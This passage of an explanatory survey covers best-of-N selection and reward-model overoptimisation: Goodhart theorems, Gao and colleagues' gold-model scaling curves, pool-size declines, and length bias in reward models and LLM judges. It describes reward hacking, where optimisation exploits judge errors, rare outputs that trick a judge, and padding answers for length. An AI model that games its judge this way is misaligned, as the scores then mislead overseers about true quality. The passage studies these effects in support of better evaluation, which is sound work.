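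*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) proves that the same pattern holds whenever quality has a maximum and the errors are independent of quality. As the pool grows, the winner's expected quality approaches the maximum if the errors are normal, and levels off between the average and the maximum if they are Laplace. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the winner's expected quality falls back to the pool's average, so if any pool size beats a random pick, some finite size is best.

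Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had already proved a similar theorem that also covers quality without a maximum. Written with Q for quality and B for the judge's error, it is

E[Q | Q + B ≥ t] → E[Q] as t → ∞

The left side is the average quality of the candidates that score at least t. As t rises, this average falls back to the average quality of all candidates. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that selection loses its whole benefit, though the result is no worse than not selecting at all.

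The theorem requires Q and B to be independent and Q to have a finite average. The error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. Subexponential means that two errors added together exceed a very high threshold about twice as often as one error does, because a single huge error is nearly always responsible. Quality must also have a lighter tail than the error, by more than a linear factor.

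The proof shows that almost all candidates above a very high threshold have ordinary quality and a huge error. Exceptional quality with an ordinary error is rarer because quality has the lighter tail, and fairly high quality with a fairly large error is much rarer because the error is subexponential. A better candidate can pass the threshold with a slightly smaller error, but the error's tail is so flat at this distance that the candidate's chance of passing is barely higher. The average quality of the candidates that pass is therefore close to that of the whole pool.

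Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse. If the tail of the error is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Much of their paper concerns training, where developers often penalise a model for moving away from its original distribution of outputs, as measured by the KL divergence. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward with an arbitrarily small divergence while true quality stays at its original level. The divergence of best-of-N is also small. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) quotes an upper bound of ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 candidates. A small divergence therefore does not guarantee that selection improves quality.

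### Do real judges have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and found little sign of them. One, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. An automated search for text with extreme scores reached 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary output, but the generator would practically never have written that text. Scores can be light-tailed even if both quality and error are heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

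This does not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause one. According to Kwa and colleagues, the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

They illustrate this with a judge much like the one in the worked model, with a quality spread of 1 and an error spread of 2, except that it scores candidates perfectly unless they are within one spread of average quality. The highest scores then go to ordinary candidates that the judge overrates, because it never overrates outstanding ones. With 256 candidates, the quality gain is about 0.4, compared with 1.26 when the judge makes the same kind of error on every candidate. Making a judge more accurate about the best and worst answers would therefore make selection from a large pool worse.

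The quality gain in this example should approach 1, because normal errors favour the best of the ordinary candidates, although Kwa and colleagues state that it eventually falls to zero. Either way it stays bounded, whereas with independent errors it would keep growing.

### Which scores matter at a given pool size

A flaw in the judge's highest scores may not affect a small pool at all. Gui and colleagues make this precise by using ranks instead of scores. A candidate's rank u is the fraction of the generator's answers that score lower, so a candidate at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of them. In their notation, Q(u) is the expected true quality of a candidate at score rank u, and V(N) is the expected true quality of the winner:

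V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

The factor N·u^(N−1) is the probability density of the winner's rank, by the same reasoning as in the formula for e_N.

As N grows, this density concentrates near u = 1. Roughly two thirds of it lies in the top 1/N of ranks, so the result depends mostly on the judge's accuracy in its top quarter of scores for a pool of four, and in its top 1.6% for a pool of 64. A flaw confined to the top 1% of scores affects 4% of selections from pools of four and 92% from pools of 256.

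The same arithmetic applies to rare exploits, meaning outputs that trick the judge into giving a very high score. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out, best-of-N can return only what the generator produces, so the chance of finding an exploit depends on how often one occurs and how many candidates are drawn. If one answer in a thousand contains an exploit, the chance of drawing at least one is 1.6% with 16 candidates and 23% with 256.

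Gui and colleagues use the formula to show that the winner's expected quality, V(N), can fall as N grows only if Q(u) falls somewhere, and that V(N) never has more peaks and troughs than Q(u). They also show that pairwise accuracy can look good even when the top 1% is bad, because it averages over all ranks, and that no experiment with pools of up to N candidates can rule out a decline in larger pools.

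### Larger errors on worse candidates

Even when the judge's errors are normally distributed, selection can do worse than random if those errors vary more for poor candidates than for good ones. Gui and colleagues prove that when the spread of the error depends on quality, the winner's expected quality approaches, as the pool grows, the level at which the spread is largest. If the spread is largest for the worst candidates, selection from a very large pool picks the worst candidates.

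*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the case where answers are either right or wrong. Scores for right answers have average μ_c and spread σ_c, and scores for wrong answers have average μ_w and spread σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-N first helps and then hurts. The turn comes at roughly

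N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

When the pool reaches N* candidates, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one. The paper presents N* as an approximation, and the pool size with the highest accuracy may differ from it.

Suppose half of the answers are right, and their scores average 1 with a spread of 1. Scores for wrong answers average 0 with a spread of 1.5. An answer that scores 2 is right 69% of the time, but this falls to 37% at a score of 4 and 12% at a score of 5. N* is about 7. If the right answers averaged 2 instead of 1, N* would be nearly 3,000, so with a modestly better judge, the decline may start only at pool sizes larger than any a team would use.

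### Simulated and real declines

Gui and colleagues first checked their theory on simulated judges. They combined three distributions of true quality, nine types of error and six correlations between score and quality, ranging from 0.5 to 0.95. For each of the 162 combinations, they drew 20,000 pools of 512 candidates.

True quality clearly declined in 24 of the 54 combinations in the main set, where quality was uniformly distributed. These 24 were exactly the combinations with the four heaviest-tailed errors. Normal and Laplace errors never produced a clear decline, and neither did the least heavy of the heavy-tailed errors, for which the theory predicts a decline only beyond 512 candidates.

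A more accurate judge delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best pool size from 12 to 32 and reduced the loss beyond that size from 0.50 to 0.30 of a quality spread.

Twelve more combinations had normally distributed errors whose spread depended on quality. When the errors were largest for the worst candidates, quality declined in four of six cases. The largest loss was 1.94 quality spreads, which left the winner worse than a random pick. In another of the four cases, the judge still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, which measures how well it orders candidates overall.

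In a test on real answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Gui and colleagues found no statistically supported decline in 15 of the 16 resulting conditions.

The exception was the reward model Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500 when it was given only the answers. The fraction of winners that were correct peaked at N = 4 and was 0.06 lower at N = 256 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.09). The 1% of answers it scored highest were correct less often than the average answer, but when it was also given the question, its top 1% were correct more often than average.

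A further test gave evidence against the missing question as the cause of the decline. When Gui and colleagues kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with the words "Question omitted", the decline was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The original test had presented the answer as if the user had written it, which may have disrupted the reward model's scoring. The top-scoring answers were shorter than the rest, so a preference for long answers does not explain the failure. They were also less likely to state a final answer in the expected form. The experiment shows that a real reward model can produce the predicted decline, but under conditions that a developer would normally avoid.

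Public data give a better idea of how common such failures are. The PPE data set contains 32 responses per prompt from four language models on five tasks, covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on each task, giving 65 combinations. In six, the eighth of responses that the reward model scored highest was correct less often than the average response. All six were on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems.

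Only one of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, clearly rose and then declined, with accuracy peaking at N = 2 and falling 0.06 by N = 32. For four others, the best pool size was 1, so any selection lowered accuracy. InternLM2-7B lost the most, 0.17 by N = 32. Those four judges were also worse than chance at ranking programs overall, so an ordinary accuracy test would have identified them. Across all 65 combinations, rank accuracy was almost as good as a measure based on the top scores at predicting where a limit on N would help.

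The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. The programs that Eurus-RM-7B scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote them, and 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. The wrong programs that the six judges scored highest were slightly longer and looked more polished than other wrong programs.

These results are good evidence against the general prediction that best-of-N collapses as pools grow. On four of the five tasks, none of the 13 reward models favoured worse responses at the top of its ranking, although none was perfect. The evidence stops at 32 candidates, and both the generators and the judges date from 2024 or earlier. The tasks also have answers that a program can check, so the results are weaker evidence about open-ended writing, where tone and length may affect the judge's scores more.

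*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) studies models that choose a robot's actions from camera images and instructions. As N grows, selection increasingly favours actions whose predicted scores are too high. This finding alone does not show that the chosen actions get worse, because overestimates also grow with N in the independent normal model, where true quality still rises.

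The rarity of declines is also weak evidence about the genuine share. Gui and colleagues measured whether correctness falls, and correctness has a ceiling. A judge can select correct answers more and more often while bias accounts for a growing part of the rise in its score, as in the table of right and wrong answers above.

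## A learned reward model checked against a stand-in for the truth

Human ratings are too slow and expensive to measure true quality in pools of thousands of candidates, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth. Others had often seen true quality fall under heavy optimisation, but nobody had carefully measured how the fall depends on the judge and the amount of selection.

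### The gold model and its proxies

The large reward model, which Gao and colleagues call the gold model, has 6 billion parameters and comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions. A generator with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, and Gao and colleagues always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they set aside 10,000 for testing.

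Gao and colleagues trained the proxies, smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the other 90,000. They then used each proxy as the judge in best-of-N and took the winner's gold score as its true quality. They shifted both scores so that the generator's average answer scored zero, which makes every score a gain over the average candidate.

One of the paper's examples uses a proxy with 12 million parameters to judge answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The first candidate, a ramble about mussels and clams, has a proxy score of −0.19 and a gold score of −0.52. The best of 10 is "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). The best of 100 describes a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and the best of 30,000 describes a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). The gold score varies irregularly for a single prompt, but its average over many prompts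 follows a smooth curve.

### Results for many pool sizes from one pool

Running best-of-N afresh for every N would waste most of the samples. OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains a more efficient estimator, which Gao and colleagues used. It starts from one large pool of m candidates, ranked by the judge from 1 (worst) to m (best), and considers every possible subset of N candidates. The candidate with rank k wins a subset if the other N − 1 members all come from the k − 1 candidates below it. Its share of the wins is therefore

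w_k = C(k − 1, N − 1) / C(m, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each candidate's true quality by w_k and adding up the results gives the expected quality of the winner.

The sixteen answers about antibiotics contain 1,820 subsets of four. The top answer wins 455 of them, or 25%, the second wins 20% and the third 16%, while the bottom three never win. Recalculating these percentages for subsets of two or eight gives the results for those sizes from the same sixteen answers. At N = 16 only one subset exists, so the estimate depends on a single winner. Estimates for neighbouring values of N share most of their candidates, so a smooth curve from one set of sixteen can still be wrong throughout.

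### How far selection moves the output

Gao and colleagues plot true reward against KL divergence instead of N, which puts selection and training on the same scale. KL divergence measures how far a procedure's outputs have moved from the generator's own. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely the procedure is to return an output than the generator is to write it, averaged over the outputs the procedure returns. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. A procedure that keeps sampling until an answer lands in the top tenth makes each of those answers ten times more likely, so its divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

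For best-of-N, the winner's score rank u has the density N·u^(N−1) from the previous section, while an ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank. The divergence is therefore

KL = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) ln(N u^(N−1)) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Picking uniformly from the top 1/N of answers would give ln N. Best-of-N gives slightly less because its winner sometimes comes from lower down.

The formula assumes that candidates never tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives the gap between the formula and the actual divergence when the generator can repeat an output, and *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) also treats the formula as an upper bound. If a generator writes only two different answers, equally often, the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large the pool. Long answers rarely repeat word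 for word, so the formula is nearly exact for them.

### A curve that rises and then falls

With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that true reward under best-of-N follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how steeply true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. True reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. The formula was found by trial and error, using pools of up to 1,000 candidates (about 6 nats). It then predicted the results of new runs with pools of up to 60,000 (about 10 nats) well.

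The worked model with a fixed genuine share accounts for the linear term. Its quality gain is proportional to e_N. For large N, e_N grows like √(2 ln N) and d grows like √(ln N), so the gain is nearly proportional to d.

| Candidates | KL (nats) | d | e_N | e_N / d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 1.30 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 2.34 | 1.32 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 2.83 | 1.33 |
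| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 1.33 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 4.27 | 1.35 |

*KL divergence of best-of-N and the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.*

The last column rises by only 5% between 4 candidates and 60,000. If the genuine share is fixed, true reward is therefore almost linear in d, with a slope of about 1.3 × σ_Q²/σ_S.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if true quality is normally distributed with spread σ_Q, no method with a given KL divergence, best-of-N or otherwise, can raise it by more than σ_Q√(2 KL). Best-of-N with a perfect judge gains e_N × σ_Q, which is 91% to 96% of that limit for the pools in the table.

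A fixed share cannot explain the quadratic term, because the slight rise in the last column would bend the line up. Some of the downward bend may come from the distribution of quality. Aouad and colleagues examined 8,192 answers to each of four prompts, and for every prompt the gold scores had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. Exceptionally good answers are then scarcer than the normal distribution implies, so even a perfect judge's gains would flatten. The gains would fall only if the judge had a further fault, such as errors that depend on quality or have heavy tails.

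Gao and colleagues attribute the linear shortfall to independent error and most of the β term to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship that holds for ordinary outputs fails for extreme ones. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it after it has stopped helping. This explanation fits the curve, but the experiment did not identify which features the proxies overrated.

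The formula also implies that the genuine share falls as d increases. The proxy's score rises roughly in proportion to d, although Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted it well. Dividing true reward by this score gives a genuine share roughly proportional to α − βd, which has fallen to about half its starting value when true reward peaks.

| Candidates | True reward (% of peak) | Judge's score (% of its value at 64) | Genuine share (% of starting value) |
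|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69 | 45 | 78 |
| 16 | 94 | 76 | 62 |
| 64 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 256 | 96 | 120 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 136 | 32 |
| 60,000 | 40 | 178 | 11 |

*The fitted formula for a hypothetical judge whose true reward peaks at 64 candidates, assuming that its score is proportional to d.*

The curve is flat near its top, so a pool four times too large or too small loses only about 5% of the peak gain. The gain would not disappear until about 890,000 candidates. The judge's score becomes misleading much earlier, since going from 64 candidates to 256 raises it by a fifth while true reward falls.

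### Larger reward models and more data

Both coefficients change smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. β shrinks as the proxy grows, so the gold score curve bends down less, and larger proxies generally lead to better gold scores.

More training data also helps, but the coefficients follow a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Beyond that point they all improve, and the larger ones generally improve faster. Repeating the same data doesn't substitute for new data. Guessing gives a prediction error of 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and training four times on the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while training once on 8,000 gave 0.655.

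The generator with 6 billion parameters started from better answers than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection. But true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer and larger models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested best-of-N on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest average true reward that each proxy reached at any pool size.

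This peak grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation between training runs, compared with 99.0% for a formula based on ln M and 80.3% for one based on √M. The √(ln M) formula implies that data has steeply diminishing returns, since √(ln M) rises by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000.

According to the theory behind the formula, no procedure that learns from M comparisons can gain more than σ_Q√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), whatever its KL divergence. Here p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Combined with the limit σ_Q√(2 KL), this implies that the KL divergence should grow like ln(pM), so the pool should grow roughly in proportion to the amount of relevant data. However, p is hard to measure. The theory also predicts that true reward levels off, so it doesn't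 explain a fall in true reward. In the experiment, each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. Some of the benefit of more data may therefore come from the variety of prompts.

### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Developers can also use a reward model in reinforcement learning, which changes the generator step by step so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this method Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve:

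R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

It also rises and then falls, but it cannot be right for very small d, where its slope grows without limit. α was nearly the same for proxies of all sizes, so they differed mainly in β. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits results from methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

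Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise true reward and to lower it again. Training can change a generator's outputs in ways that add to the divergence without affecting true reward or the reward model's score, so the two methods can reach the same divergence with different amounts of optimisation. In OpenAI's experience, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true reward started to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 candidates to reach the same divergence.

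The two methods look much more alike when compared by the proxy's score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but later reached a higher peak in true reward than best-of-N. Penalising divergence during training did not increase true reward at a given divergence, and worked like stopping the training early.

### What the gold model leaves out

In the riddle, the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, although most people would call the sponge the right answer. The experiment counts this error as true quality. If the gold model and its proxies both overrated long answers, the experiment would also count extra length as quality and overstate the genuine share of the gains. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the mismatch between proxy and labels, not the mismatch between labels and what people want. They also warn that reward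 models may be very similar to one another, which could make the synthetic results a poor guide to real judges.

The proxies' errors also come from a different source than those of a judge trained on human preferences. The gold model labelled every pair by one consistent rule, so a proxy went wrong because it was too small or had seen too little data. Human raters are inconsistent, and they sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good. With more labels, the inconsistency averages out, but the judge learns the raters' shared preference for such answers more accurately. Aouad and colleagues tested random inconsistency by drawing labels that disagreed with the gold scores in 33.6% of pairs, and the peak still grew in much the same way with more data. They did not test a systematic preference.

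### When later work finds a decline

According to Aminian and colleagues, overoptimisation requires errors in the judge. It sets in only when selection is strong enough for the harm from those errors to outweigh the benefit. Weaker selection may be one reason declines were rare in Gui and colleagues' pools of 32 candidates, since Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000. Gui and colleagues also measured correctness instead of a continuous score on open-ended prompts, and many of the judges they tested were larger than the 2022 proxies.

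Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, ask whether any other way of using the same candidates and judge scores could do better. They measure success by win rate, the probability that the selected answer is truly better than an ordinary answer from the generator, with ties counting half. The judge's pairwise error, ε, is the rate at which it disagrees with the truth about two ordinary answers. Their bound concerns the shortfall in win rate against some better model that the selection tries to match. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

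shortfall ≤ Nε + C(N)

The first term is the harm from the judge's errors. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of any answer by at most N, so an error that affects a fraction ε of ordinary comparisons can affect at most a fraction Nε of comparisons that involve winners. The second term, C(N), accounts for good answers that are too rare in the generator's output to appear in a pool of N, and it shrinks as N grows. In one case that Sriraman and Block work out, C(N) falls like 1/N. The best pool size then grows like 1/√ε, so cutting the judge's error to a quarter doubles the best pool size.

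They also prove that every selection rule has cases in which it does no better than this bound at the best N, up to a logarithmic factor. In this sense best-of-N is optimal when N is chosen well, although too large an N can do harm. Choosing randomly from the top-scoring fraction of the pool, instead of always taking the top scorer, gives the same guarantee and avoids the harm from too large an N.

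Huang and colleagues (2025) had concluded that best-of-N is not optimal, but they measured average quality instead of win rate. Suppose one answer in a thousand is a disaster worth −1,000 points, other answers differ by a point or two, and the judge always scores the disaster highest. With 100 candidates, best-of-N returns a disaster 9.5% of the time. This lowers the win rate by at most 9.5 percentage points, but average quality by about 95 points. Win rate is a reasonable measure for chat answers that differ mainly in how much people like them, but average quality is the relevant measure where a few answers could do serious harm.

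The optimality result is also a worst-case guarantee, and it is little help in choosing N for the judges in common use. At a pairwise accuracy of 80%, ε is 0.2, and Nε reaches 1 with five candidates. A win rate cannot fall short by more than 1, so beyond that point the bound rules out no outcome. In the worked model, the answer selected by a judge with the same accuracy keeps improving as the pool grows.

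## Length: separating a reward gain into longer answers and better ones

The experiments with a gold model measured how far a judge's score departs from true quality, but they did not identify which features the judge overrates. Length is the easiest feature to test for, because a program can count the words in every answer. To separate the part of a score gain that comes with longer answers from the rest, researchers mainly either compare answers of similar length or fit a regression that includes length.

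### Comparing answers of similar length

Suppose a team runs best-of-N on 100 questions. It keeps the winner and one random candidate for each question, then sorts the winners and the random candidates into bands by length.

| Length | Random candidates | Average score | Winners | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | 50 | 5.0 | 10 | 5.4 |
| 200–399 words | 30 | 6.0 | 30 | 6.4 |
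| 400–599 words | 20 | 7.0 | 60 | 7.4 |
| All | 100 | 5.7 | 100 | 6.9 |

*An invented example of comparison within length bands.*

The winners score 1.2 points more than the random candidates overall, but only 0.4 points more within each length band. The other 0.8 points come from the shift towards long answers, which this judge scores higher whether or not they won. (If the difference varied between bands, the team would average it, weighting each band by its number of answers.) Length accounts for two thirds of the reported gain. The remaining third can include noise and credit for tone or formatting as well as quality.

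Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, applied this method to reinforcement learning. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three data sets, each with its own reward model. WebGPT contains people's preferences between long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions, with upvotes determining the better answer. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote one answer to be helpful and another to be unhelpful. For each data set, Singhal and colleagues compared the rewards of answers from before and after training in bands 20 tokens wide. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

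| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bands | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain within bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
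| Win rate, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

*Results from Singhal and colleagues. Win rates are against the model before reinforcement learning.*

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer answers. The exact share is uncertain because the average length more than doubled, so few answers from before and after training fell in the same length bands. In a second run, a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model kept answers closer to their original length. Gains within length bands then made up 15% of the total gain, which was much smaller than in the first run. On Stack, answers were already close to the length limit before training, so lengthening them could add less to the reward.

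The reward models also tended to score longer answers higher among responses to the same prompt, which is the comparison best-of-N makes. In sets of eight, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack. If scores and lengths are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of eight answers is on average 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations longer than the mean. The fraction of the score gain associated with length is the square of the correlation, or roughly 30% to 52%. Training on WebGPT relied on length even more, possibly because training can produce much longer answers than the original model usually writes.

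The preference data favoured length far less than the reward models did. Always choosing the longer answer would match the labels in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports a similarly strong link between length and reward in 4,000 responses scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's preference data.

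### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards an answer only for being close to a target length L:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Models trained on this formula beat the original model about as often as models trained on the learned reward. A panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models judged the comparisons, and these annotators may themselves be biased towards long answers.

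However, the annotators did not simply reward length. Picking the longest of eight answers, which is best-of-N with length as the judge, gave longer answers on WebGPT than training on length did (141 tokens against 118) but a lower win rate. Training on length must therefore have changed something else. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model ruled out repetitive filler, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. If this explanation is right, pressure to write more can improve answers, and some of the gain that comes with length is a gain in quality.

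### Regression with length as a covariate

A regression estimates the effect of length from all the answers at once. If the answers in the three bands of the invented example average 100, 300 and 500 words, this equation fits every average in the table:

score = 4.5 + 0.5 × (words / 100) + 0.4 × winner

The last variable is 1 for winners and 0 for random candidates. Winners average 400 words and random candidates 240, so length contributes 160 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.8 points. The remaining 0.4 points are the winners' advantage at equal length, as before.

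The two methods agree here because the invented scores rise in a straight line with length, which real scores may not do. Comparing answers within length bands works whatever the shape of the relationship between score and length, but it needs enough answers of similar length in both sets. Regression can compare sets whose lengths barely overlap, but the result then depends on the assumed shape.

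Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used regression to correct a popular test of chat models. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo judges whether a model's answer is better than a baseline answer, which GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The regression predicts the judge's preference as

log-odds of a win = m + φ × tanh(d / s) + i

Here m is the difference between the two models, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences in length, and i adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The coefficient φ measures the judge's response to length, and the tanh function makes very large differences in length count for little more than large ones. Setting d to zero gives the predicted win rate for answers of equal length.

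Suppose m is 0.2, φ is 0.8 and i is zero. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline has log-odds of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.81, or a 69% chance of winning. With d = 0, the log-odds are 0.2 and the chance is 55%.

The correction made the test much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the corrected rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with people's votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.07). People on Chatbot Arena may favour long answers too, so the higher correlation suggests that the judge favoured length more than they did.

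The correction also creates a new way to cheat, because a developer could cut off a model's bad answers so that the regression attributes the losses to short length. Dubois and colleagues limited this by penalising large values of φ.

### When longer answers are better

Both methods treat everything correlated with length as bias, so they also remove the value of useful content that makes an answer longer. For example, a longer answer about antibiotics may explain that they attack structures that viruses don't have, which a reader would want to know.

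In the invented example, suppose that 0.3 of the 0.5 points per hundred words reflects real quality. The winners' extra 160 words then add 0.48 points of quality. Leaving aside noise and other biases, quality accounts for 0.88 of the 1.2-point gain, or 73%, compared with 33% if all the credit for length is bias.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide a judge's assessment of quality into desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer. To separate the effect of length from that of information, they had GPT-4 compare its ordinary answers with altered ones. Answers that repeated the same text three times, adding length but no information, lost more often than they won. Long answers full of unrelated detail also lost. When GPT-4 wrote new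 answers instead, detailed ones beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. They conclude that length affects the verdict mainly through the information it adds.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 did not reward length as such, although a triple copy is an obvious defect and we can infer little from it about subtler padding. It is weaker evidence that the rest reflects quality. Hu and colleagues measure information by conditional entropy, which is high when a text is hard to predict, so an irrelevant anecdote can raise it as much as a useful explanation can.

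*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that judges comparing answers about images often favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. In the original test data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. With that share raised to 50%, their accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

How much information a reader wants also depends on the situation. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) points out that a request for information about a tennis player could call for a few sentences or several pages. It therefore adds a word limit to each prompt. Any answer over the limit loses, and a judge compares only the answers that comply. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit in almost half of its answers.

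### What judge scores cannot determine

No analysis of the judge's scores alone can determine how much of the 0.5 points per hundred words is quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for pairwise verdicts. Leaving out position bias, their model is

log-odds that a beats b = (q_a − q_b) + c × (x_a − x_b)

Here q is an answer's quality, x is its amount of the bias feature and c is the strength of the bias. If c falls by any amount δ and every answer's quality rises by δ times its x, the two changes cancel in every comparison and the predicted verdicts stay the same. A judge that gives a detailed answer one point too many is therefore indistinguishable from an unbiased judge given a detailed answer that is one point better. Numerical scores don't resolve this, because they depend only on the sum of quality and bias.

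More data does not help determine c. Xu and colleagues fitted the model with different values of c to 48 pools of real verdicts, the largest with 6,320 comparisons. In every pool, adjusting the qualities made all the values of c fit equally well.

Any definite estimate of length bias from a regression therefore depends on an assumption. Length-controlled AlpacaEval gives each model one overall quality, adjusted for the instruction, so it attributes any remaining link between length and winning to the judge. Xu and colleagues' correction assumes that quality and the bias feature are uncorrelated across answers. In their simulations, the correction helped less as the true correlation rose, and it did harm once the correlation passed a threshold that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the settings.

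Two kinds of extra data can replace the assumption. The first is pairs of answers with the same content, one terse and one elaborate. Each pair is designed to be equal in quality, so the judge's preference between the two answers measures c directly. This works only if the elaboration doesn't improve the answer, which someone still has to decide.

The second is a small set of trusted verdicts, from people or a stronger judge. Xu and colleagues apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with these verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected one. With at least ten trusted verdicts, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. The trials reused 60 pools, so the true rate of harmful corrections could be as high as 6%. The rule also misses many useful corrections. Even with 40 trusted verdicts, it applied the correction in only 59% of the trials where length was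 a bias.

### Fifteen judges and the wrong top five

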